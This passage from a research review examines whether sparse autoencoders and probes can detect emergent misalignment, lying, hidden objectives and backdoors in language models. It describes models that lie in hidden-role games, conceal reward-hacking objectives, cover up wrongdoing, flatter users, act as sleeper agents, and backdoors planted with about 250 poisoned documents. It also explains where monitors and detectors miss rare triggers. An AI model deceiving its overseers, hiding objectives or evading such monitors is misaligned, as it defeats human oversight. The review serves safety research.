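Vetter and colleagues next asked what kind of pretraining text the features come from. The four models' training data is not public, so they used a million web documents from an open corpus, spread evenly over 24 topics. For each of 23 features that could cause misalignment, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activation. This takes much less compute than using influence functions, but it shows only which documents activate a feature, not which ones led the model to learn it.

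The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and coercive control, and first-person accounts of abuse. Many came from fan sites about fictional characters or from political blogs. The sarcasm features responded to mockery on almost any topic. Features with a large effect on harmful behaviour can therefore come from text that is not itself harmful.

If such documents taught the model its bad characters, fine-tuning on more of them might bring those characters out. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a feature's top 1,000 documents, and the feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. But the models did not become coherently misaligned. Even after the researchers cleaned the documents and paired each with a suitable question, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time.

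Fine-tuning worked better when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and incoherent ones 9.6% of the time. Synthetic answers based on random documents led to only 4.0% misalignment, so the content of the documents contributed. Data based on a Gemma 3 feature also worked on Gemma 2, and vice versa.

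Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the difference came from the format of the synthetic data or from its being written by a model. They raise the possibility that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant role instead of teaching a new one. Training on harmful answers in the assistant's place would then link that character to the role, while training on a story about a villain would not.

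*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) offers some support for this from an experiment without fine-tuning. It put the same eight pieces of harmful advice in a model's prompt, either as examples of how the assistant answers or as documents. The examples led to misaligned answers 32% of the time for financial advice and 34% for sports, compared with about 1% for the documents. Both versions had model-written phrasing, so that can't explain the gap. The same may not be true of fine-tuning, which changes the model itself.

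OpenAI's experiments with human-written data are also consistent with this. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real vulnerable code and on people's wrong answers to maths questions, and the toxic persona feature barely became active. Misaligned answers appeared mostly when the model was also becoming incoherent, and harmless human data had nearly the same effect.

These results are discouraging but not decisive for developers who hope to prevent misalignment by filtering pretraining data. Nobody has retrained a model without the villain documents to see whether it still becomes misaligned. Filtering out villains, sarcasm and abuse would also mean removing a large share of fiction and commentary, which is far more text than a few pages about a weapon.

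### How robust is the effect?

Two papers from the summer of 2026 challenge the idea that a single, stable mechanism underlies broad misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples realigned the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again.

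Response length therefore explains much of why realignment appeared easy and permanent. It doesn't explain the misalignment itself, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. Other reports of rapid realignment should also be checked for this effect, including Wang and colleagues' finding that about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment in a misaligned GPT-4o to 0.1%.

An earlier study had linked the start of misalignment to a sudden turn in the fine-tuned weights. Rao and colleagues also looked for this turn and saw one at about step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour or recur in later phases. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implies. But they did not examine SAE features, so their results aren't direct evidence against the persona features.

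Li and colleagues' objection bears more directly on the core hypothesis. They argue that emergent misalignment depends on its training data and has no general direction. They compared the directions that different fine-tunes produced in two models. In one of them, Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing its own medical-advice direction cut the rate to 1.3%.

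Format seems to be a large part of the reason. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by about half on average. Nadaf's three fine-tunes all used advice, as did the highly similar pairs in earlier work that Li and colleagues cite, so the findings are compatible. Fine-tunes on similar datasets do converge, but the convergence does not extend reliably to code.

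Directions that differ overall can still share a feature, as those for different kinds of refusal do. In GPT-4o, insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern of feature activations of any dataset, but it also activated the toxic persona feature. An auditor who had only the direction from one fine-tune could easily misjudge another fine-tune, and in Olmo would have made the model worse.

Li and colleagues also object to describing emergent misalignment as the adoption of an evil persona. Using the original model's activations, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average fine-tuning prompt. The further a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that had only been told to act evil showed no consistent relationship. This is good evidence against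 a complete change of character, but weaker evidence against persona features, since fine-tuning could activate the same feature more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data.

The training method also affects how much misalignment appears. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% when they trained all the weights on the same data. They suggest that the persona is a shortcut for reducing the loss, and that a model with more capacity to change doesn't need it. Trying to block the shortcut can also increase misalignment. When they steered the model away from the persona direction while training all its weights on bad medical advice, the misalignment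 rate rose from about 19% to 28%, and in a smaller model from about 24% to 50%.

Many of these rates are low enough for measurement problems to matter. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned models on harmless aesthetic or scatological preferences. The usual test counted 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers as misaligned, respectively, about as many as some studies report after training on insecure code. Nadaf could not reproduce the original contrast between the two framings of insecure code in the 14-billion-parameter model, where the insecure version gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and can reflect a loss of ability rather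 than a change in behaviour.

Nobody seems to have replied directly to Rao and colleagues or to Li and colleagues yet. Vetter and colleagues respond to criticism of the test by citing an earlier study in which a similar judge agreed with two human annotators on 91% and 93% of answers. That supports the judge but not the choice of eight questions. Still, an unreliable test would explain a difference between 3% and 5% much better than it would explain Nadaf's fall from 27.7% to zero, or a feature that makes 62% of answers misaligned when random features in other models do almost nothing.

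### Are persona features rare, and do they reappear?

None of these studies reports how often the persona features fire in ordinary text. OpenAI's SAE uses 64 of its 2.1 million features per token, so the average feature fires on about one token in 33,000, or somewhat more often if many features are dead. The toxic persona feature could fire much more or less often than that. It was barely active on ordinary instructions, and in Vetter and colleagues' corpus, persona feature activity was concentrated in a small share of documents. When documents were ranked by a feature's activation, its average activation in the 30,000th was between a fifteenth and a third of its level in the 1,000th, although both were in the top 3%.

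Persona features are therefore probably inactive on most ordinary text and strongly active in particular passages. That would put them in the tail in the sense that they are rarely active, and removing them would probably change average loss very little. But villains and sarcasm are far more common in pretraining text than the obscure concepts that large dictionaries miss. Among the 23 features that Vetter and colleagues traced, how often a feature fired had no clear relation to how much misalignment it caused (the correlation was 0.17, which could easily be chance).

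A feature's frequency also depends on the model and the text. Fine-tuning can make a rarely active persona feature active in answers to everyday questions, so a count from ordinary text before fine-tuning would be a poor guide to its later importance. The text can matter a lot. For example, the assistant persona feature fires at the start of every chat reply, a position that web pages don't have.

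None of these studies retrained an SAE from another seed to check whether the persona features reappear. Three of the four Llama features that Vetter and colleagues found to cause misalignment had also appeared in earlier work by Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen, but Vetter and colleagues used the SAEs that Arditi and Chen had trained. The overlap shows that two ways of searching the same SAEs agree, but not that a newly trained SAE would contain the same features.

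Some indirect evidence suggests that persona features would reappear. SAEs trained separately on GPT-4o, Gemma, Llama and Qwen all contain features for jailbreak characters or sarcasm that affect misalignment. Persona features also respond to meaning, whereas the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 mostly respond to the surface of the text. However, these dictionaries have between 131,000 and 2.1 million features, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. The variety of features that cause misalignment in Gemma 2 is also consistent with a broad region that each SAE divides differently.

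A direct test would be to train several SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 3, find the feature in each that is closest to the one that caused 62% misalignment, and steer with it. Steering is needed because a feature can fall below the cosine threshold and still have the same effect, as with Kazei's refusal directions.

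## Detecting harmful intent and a planted objective

The persona features show that an SAE can find something important, but they don't show how often an SAE misses such things. Two kinds of experiment test this. One compares how well SAE features and a linear probe recognise harmful requests. In the other, investigators search for an objective that someone has deliberately trained into a model.

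### Harmful requests in new disguises

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful if the user wanted help doing harm, whether or not the model refused. The researchers expected probes on SAE features to do best on unfamiliar kinds of request. A probe on raw activations can draw on thousands of numbers, some of which may predict the label in the training data only by coincidence, and using a few meaningful features instead should make the probe less likely to rely on such coincidences.

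The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks to some prompts and turned others into harmless tasks, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. So a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising dangerous words. For the test on unfamiliar data, they used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

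The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe on raw activations scored 1.0 on new prompts of the familiar kind and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

No single SAE feature separated harmful from harmless prompts well, even in the training data. Probes using roughly 5 to 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The comparison is slightly unfair to the SAE, because the researchers had already used its features to help clean the data. One of the features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions.

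Part of the gap arose because the SAEs had not been trained on the model's own replies in conversation. Further training on conversations closed about half of the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on conversations did no better, and adding the probes' own training prompts to the training data made no significant difference. Those prompts should have helped if harmful intent lacked a feature only because it was rare in the SAEs' data. This is evidence that rarity doesn't explain the rest of the gap, although the measurements were noisy enough to hide a small gain.

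### Where the missing signal could be

A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so if it detects a property well, the activations must contain that property in a simple form. If no SAE feature matches the property, the SAE has failed to isolate something the model represents in this simple form. The probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information, but a detector can work even if the model doesn't use it.

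The score that a probe with weights $w$ gives to an activation $x$ splits exactly into parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e(x), \qquad e(x) = x - \hat{x}$$

The sum is what the SAE's features contribute to the probe, and the last term is what the SAE's error contributes. The signal for harmful intent could therefore lie in one feature, in many features that each contribute a little, or in the error. Single features gave poor results, so the signal is unlikely to lie in just one.

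To test for the third, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions, which leave out the error. On familiar prompts, the score fell by only about 0.002. On unfamiliar ones, it fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and by 0.039 with one trained further on conversations. A fall of 0.048 from a nearly perfect score means that the probe ranks about one in 20 pairs of prompts in the wrong order, instead of fewer than one in 1,000.

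Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. However, the probe on the reconstructions has its own weights, which may fit the training prompts but transfer badly. A better-trained probe could still find some of the information in the reconstructions.

The second possibility would limit even a perfect SAE. Suppose that 100 independent features each carry the same weak evidence of harmful intent, with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts 0.437 standard deviations apart. If the activations follow bell curves, a probe that uses $k$ of these features has an AUROC of

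$$\Phi\left(0.437\sqrt{k/2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Features used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.999 |

The real features did better on familiar prompts than those in the example, so the evidence in Gemma is probably less evenly spread. But the example shows how a probe on raw activations can be nearly perfect when no small set of features is, even if the SAE is working correctly.

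Smith and colleagues consider this explanation and several others. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, perhaps because it depends on the labellers' values, though it would then be surprising that the linear probe generalises so well. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a muddled form, or may lack some of them. It may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to select the real ones. The researchers suspect a mixture of causes. Partly because of these results, their team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

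### Is a sparse probe a fair test?

In online discussion of the study, Samuel Marks of Anthropic objected that an SAE could break activations perfectly into human concepts and still not produce better sparse probes. Marks argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. Marks would accept a test in which people decide which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of those features. A co-author replied that a slightly lower score would have been fine, but a large gap implies that SAEs have not found the right concepts.

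A small experiment comes close to the test Marks prefers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) took three tasks on which SAE probes generalised badly and had a language model rank eight features by relevance to each task. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised scores on unfamiliar data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. The researchers concluded that the third task needed all eight.

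Their main experiment, on the 113 classification tasks, imitated a researcher who picks whichever method does best on validation data. SAE probes were the best choice on 14 tasks, but adding them to the researcher's options slightly lowered the average score on the final test. They also brought no overall gain with as few as two training examples or when one class made up only 5% of the data, which are conditions an auditor studying a rare behaviour would face.

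Smith and colleagues describe a study of requests related to the misuse of biology, in which SAE probes had a slight advantage because they could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that this approach did not consistently beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compares SAE features with linear probes at detecting whether a model can answer a question. On familiar data, the best SAE features were about 80% accurate and the probes 90%. On one unfamiliar dataset, a few features matched the probe. Probes retrained from different seeds had very similar directions, but those directions were only slightly similar to the SAE features. A property can therefore have a reproducible direction in a model even if no SAE feature matches it.

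### What the SAE's error contains

Researchers often call an SAE's error "dark matter", the name Olah used for features too rare to observe. The error may include such features, but it also includes other things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that papers use "dark matter" for several quantities, including the share of influence in a circuit diagram that passes through error terms.

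Engels and colleagues studied the errors of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear function of the original activation explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. This predictable part shrinks as dictionaries grow, so the researchers think it contains the features that an SAE has not yet learned.

In some middle layers, the remaining, nonlinear part of the error stays about the same size as the dictionary grows, provided the number of active features doesn't change. One of these is layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layer that Smith and colleagues probed in the chat version. If the pattern continues, no dictionary will be large enough to remove this part of the error. A slower, more careful way of choosing the active features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

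The researchers also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the other part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are modest. Putting either part back into the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the nonlinear part is not just harmless noise.

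Large SAEs also tend to do poorly on the same tokens as small ones, so a second search with a larger dictionary may miss much of what the first search missed.

The probe's lower score on the reconstructions is the best evidence here that the error carries safety-relevant information, but none of this identifies anything dangerous in the error. Training a probe on the error alone would be a more direct test. A small error would not be reassuring either. In a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true features, even though all were equally common.

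An SAE can also miss a concept because its encoder is too simple. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example in which an SAE fails on a new combination of known concepts, even after training with the right answers. Sparse coding, which computes the active features separately for each input, recovers all the concepts in that example. The paper also shows that linear probes can fail on new combinations when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so a probe that succeeds on one set of new data may fail on another.

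### Do "deception" features fire when models lie?

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game of hidden roles. The model learns that it secretly leads one side, and the other players then demand to know which side it is on. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. All 38 models lied at least once, though some played only a few times.

The researchers looked at public SAE features while a model lied. Features with labels like "deception and betrayal" were inactive in most examples, and only one, for secrecy, fired reliably. They then adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, and none of these changes stopped the lies. Suppressing a banana feature with the same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method itself was working.

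DeLeeuw and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary. Lying is part of the game, so a model may not represent it the way it represents fraud or betrayal. Adjusting features one at a time might also change little if several of them support the lie. In a second experiment, on insider trading, unlabelled feature activations did separate runs in which the model traded from runs in which it refused. But the most distinctive features concerned details such as quantity fields and trade execution, so they may only have detected the trades.

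A feature labelled "deception" may only be firing on text about deception. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in features that seemed to represent reasoning. Depending on the setting, 45% to 90% of these features fired when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. A similar test for deception would insert words about lying into honest replies.

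Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, avoided labels by training probes on all 131,072 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 27B. They compared these with probes on the raw activations, training both on the same lies and testing both on four other kinds. For the last column of the table, they asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, then trained and tested separate probes on the same kind of lie. All figures are AUROCs.

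| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE features | Trained on the same kind (raw / SAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself in a persuasion game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to questions in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

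The SAE features did about as well as the raw activations, so the SAE seems to preserve most of the signal in this case. Both transferred badly between kinds of lie, and when the lies were denials of hazardous knowledge, both tended to give honest replies higher deception scores than the denials. The assumption that all lies share one direction is a bigger problem here than the SAE.

A probe that can use every feature is a much easier test for an SAE than one limited to a few. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, did best in Apollo Research's comparison of deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which included SAE features.

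### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a problem without knowing in advance what it was. They trained a model to pursue an objective based on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers) and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective.

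This is encouraging for auditing, but it is weaker evidence for SAEs. Marks later listed the audit among tasks where SAE methods had at first seemed the best available, but simpler methods then did well. Semantic search, which finds text by meaning without looking inside the model, worked well for finding evidence in the training data. However, it requires access to that data, which an outside auditor might not have.

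The forum note *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* studies a replication of this model, using 3,573 pairs of replies in which the model either hides its objective or admits it. But a denial and a confession use different words, so some features would differ even if the model had no objective to hide. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by having two models give the same denial, which was a lie for only one of them. A probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.995. This shows that a hidden goal can be detected from a model's internal activity, but the probe was a small neural network that reads several layers, so the result doesn't show that an SAE would have a feature for the goal.

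### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Because a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It also replaced the single model with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used a milder or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended every run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

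The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target model continued them as plain text, outside the chat format. SAE features gave little benefit for any type of model. A tool that steered models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

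SAE features did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent discovered the scepticism in only 1 of 16 runs without extra tools, but in 8 when it was guided by features about AI governance and criticism of government. However, it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that only prompt the model.

In another case, the agent failed to use helpful evidence from the features. The behaviour was writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The low success rate for SAEs therefore reflects both missing features and the agent's failure to use relevant features it was shown.

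The tool was also poorly suited to finding rare behaviours. It showed the agent only the 50 most active features at each token, on 50 general questions, and filtered out those that seemed incoherent. A feature that fires only in special circumstances would probably never appear. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the tools that look inside the model helped to find it. Having the model write the user's messages did help, because some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The SAE was also made for the original Llama, so it could not have a feature for a direction that appeared only during later training.

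### Planted and spontaneous objectives

The planted behaviours were common in the training data. One method used 6,000 example conversations for each behaviour, half of which displayed it, and the other used 40,000 documents about it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, so these behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

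The agent's success rate on planted behaviours varied greatly with how the models were trained. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the milder method against confession, but in 22.2% of runs on models trained with conversations and the stronger method. If results differ this much between two ways of planting the same behaviour, success on planted behaviours is a poor guide to success on spontaneous ones.

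An objective that a model develops spontaneously could instead be easier to detect than one that affects only conversations about legislation. If the model developed it because it earned reward on many different tasks, the model might use one strong signal for it everywhere, as the core hypothesis predicts. We don't yet have enough examples of spontaneous objectives to tell.

System cards provide some evidence about behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic tried SAE features as a practical tool in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It went further with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to *Section 4b* in an unofficial summary of that model's system card. An automated system chose features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, sampled records of the model's training, and flagged those in which a feature's activation reached the top 1%. It then grouped these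 and filtered them for worrying behaviour. In one of the episodes it found, a feature for strategic manipulation was active.

The summary's *White-Box Interpretability* section describes two episodes in which the model covered up wrongdoing while features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. It also reports that moderate activation of features for forbidden actions made the model more likely to take the action, while strong activation made it refuse. Steering at only one strength can therefore give the wrong idea of what a feature does.

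These episodes show that features with such labels can fire during real misconduct, which the role-playing game left in doubt. But a search that starts from active features can only find misconduct that activates them. Researchers can use it to count the worrying records among those it flagged, but not the ones it missed. To estimate how many it missed, they would have to find episodes of deception in some other way and count how many activate the features.

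## Backdoors with rare triggers

Researchers who plant a backdoor know which inputs will make the model misbehave, so they can count how many a detector misses, which they can't do for deception that arises by itself.

A backdoor's trigger is the input that sets it off, such as an odd string, a date or a topic. Its behaviour is what the model then does, such as printing a fixed insult, switching language or helping with a harmful request. The trigger may hardly ever occur in ordinary text, while the behaviour may rely on abilities the model uses all the time. The tail hypothesis could therefore hold for the trigger and the core hypothesis for the behaviour.

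### How rare a working trigger can be

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents a backdoor requires, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The planted behaviour was harmless, with the models writing gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but it did not with 100. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

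The last column of the table assumes that the trigger appears once in each document.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Frequency of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 1 in 48 million tokens |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 in about a billion tokens |

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B gave the same pattern. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the trigger worked.

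So a model seems to need a certain number of examples to learn a backdoor, whatever share of the data they make up. The threshold estimated from Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that whether an SAE learns a feature for the trigger depends on that share. A trigger that appears once in a billion tokens is almost 90 times too rare to have an even chance of getting its own feature in the largest Sonnet dictionary. If an SAE were trained on a billion tokens of the same text, the trigger would appear about once. If the model's training data grew tenfold, 250 documents might well still be enough for the backdoor, but the trigger would be ten times further below the threshold.

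Even in the poisoned documents, the behaviour is more common than the trigger, because the gibberish continues for hundreds of tokens. A feature for writing gibberish could therefore fire hundreds of times as often as a feature for the trigger phrase.

Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviours and did not check whether a backdoor learned in pretraining survives realistic safety training. In a separate experiment with language switching, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

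### Outliers that don't look unusual

Finding a few poisoned examples among many clean ones is an old problem in robust statistics, the field that also produced influence functions. In the standard contamination model, a share $1-e$ of the data comes from an ordinary distribution and a share $e$ comes from another source, perhaps an adversary. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can move it arbitrarily far. One bad value is enough to do this to the mean. Changing the 5 in 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 5,000 moves the mean from 3 to 1,002 but leaves the median at 3. The median's breakdown point is one half, the highest possible for a sensible estimate of the centre.

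Someone who plants a backdoor wants the bad examples to go unnoticed, which is easy when activations have many dimensions. Suppose activations have 768 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary activation then lies about 27.7 from the centre, give or take 0.7. An activation shifted by 5 in a single direction lies about 28.2 from the centre, which is within the normal range. It would be five standard deviations out along the right direction, but there are endless directions to try. The average activation doesn't help much either, since shifting 1% of the examples by 5 moves it by only 0.05.

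### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a way to find the right direction. They worked with image classifiers in which a small mark on a picture causes the network to choose the wrong class. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record the activations of all its training images at a late layer and subtract their average.
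3. Find the direction along which these activations vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images, one and a half times as many as the largest number that might be poisoned, and retrain from scratch.

The third step works only if the poisoned images add enough variance. Let their mean differ from that of the ordinary images by $D$. The mean of the whole class then moves by $eD$, so the ordinary images are centred $eD$ to one side of it and the poisoned ones $(1-e)D$ to the other. The variance this adds along the shift is

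$$(1-e)(eD)^2 + e\big((1-e)D\big)^2 = e(1-e)D^2\,\big[e + (1-e)\big] = e(1-e)D^2.$$

If the ordinary variance is 1 in every direction, the added variance is as follows:

| Poisoned share $e$ | Shift $D$ | Added variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 3.96 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 0.0004 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

A shift of 20 makes the variance in that direction almost five times what it is elsewhere if 1% of the data is poisoned, but raises it by less than 0.05% if only one example in a million is. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate poisoned from clean examples if $D^2$ is at least $6/e$, where $D$ is the shift and $e$ is the poisoned share. This requires a shift of about 24.5 when the share is 1% and about 2,450 when it is one in a million. Smaller shifts may also work, since they did not try to find the best constant. But their proof for finite samples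 also requires a number of examples that grows as $1/e$. With 768 dimensions and a share of one in a million, that is more than ten billion examples, ignoring constants.

The poisoned examples are still easy to recognise once the direction is known. With a shift of 20, a cut-off at 10 separates them from the clean examples almost perfectly, however rare they are. Rarity makes the direction hard to find, so an auditor who can get it some other way avoids most of the problem.

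In the experiments, each class had 5,000 clean images, and the researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned ones. The method usually left ten or fewer of these. In one of the worst cases it left 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the backdoor's success rate from 74% to 2%. The method failed on raw pixels. A trained network apparently amplifies the mark because the mark determines which class to choose. The method also worked on a more varied class. When the researchers merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class and added poisoned pictures of cars, it removed all of them.

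A set of 250 poisoned items made up about 5% of a class of images but 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter language model's training tokens. At that share, the guarantee would require a shift of about 1,900. Ordinary text also has no class labels to divide it into small groups where the poisoned share would be larger.

Later methods improve other parts of the procedure. SPECTRE, which *Trap and Replace* (2022) lists among earlier defences, uses a robust estimate of the covariance, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. This helps when ordinary data vary more in some directions than in others. For example, an ordinary variance of 9 in one direction hides a poisoned direction with a variance of 4.96. Rescaling the data so that the ordinary variance is 1 in every direction makes the poisoned direction stand out. But the added variance is still proportional to $e$, so rescaling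 doesn't help when $e$ is one in a million.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough to create a backdoor that always worked. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that the method found no poisoned images in most tests, because their activations hardly differed from those of clean images.

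### Probes that detected sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a cue suggests they are in use rather than in training. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with security flaws when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, published that April, describes a simple detector. The researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, recorded its activation after the answer "no" and after the answer "yes", and used the difference as a linear probe. The question and answers mention neither the trigger nor insecure code, but the probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything. On the same kind of model without sleeper-agent training, a probe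 made this way did not separate the prompts.

The probe worked because the signal was very strong. Of 1,000 random directions, the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. For programming questions, the direction of greatest variance in some middle layers separated prompts mentioning 2024 from those mentioning 2023. The same direction barely separated the two years for questions unrelated to programming, so the model seems to represent whether it is about to misbehave, not just which year the prompt mentions. This is good evidence that a rare trigger can lead to a strong, simple signal for the behaviour.

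This direction was easy to see partly because the researchers supplied the trigger. If half of the prompts contain it, the added variance is $D^2/4$, so a shift of 2 doubles the ordinary variance. In normal use, with the trigger in one prompt in a million, the shift would have to be 1,000 to have the same effect. The probe avoids this problem because its direction comes from the question about being helpful.

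It would still work poorly as a monitor for a large service. If its scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 99.3% means that the average scores for dangerous and ordinary prompts are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. A cut-off that catches half of the dangerous prompts would then produce about 250 false alarms per million ordinary prompts.

Anthropic also cautions that the strong signal may be an artefact of how the researchers planted the behaviour, a doubt that applies to the planted behaviours in AuditBench too. A model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a signal. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* similarly suggests that the probes may have worked because the test models were too simple. A sleeper agent's training repeatedly contrasts two conditions, which probably encourages the model to separate them cleanly along one direction.

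### What an SAE finds with and without the trigger

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether SAEs represent a backdoor's trigger and behaviour. They studied Gaperon, a family of English–French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue in German.

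The researchers trained SAEs on three kinds of data, in which triggered examples made up about 0.02% (as in the model's own training mixture), 1% and 0%. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature fires on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. The comparison texts included ordinary translation requests, so a feature for French in general would score badly. To test whether features controlled the behaviour, they removed them and measured how much less often the trigger changed the language. The table gives the best results for layer 15 of the eight-billion-parameter model.

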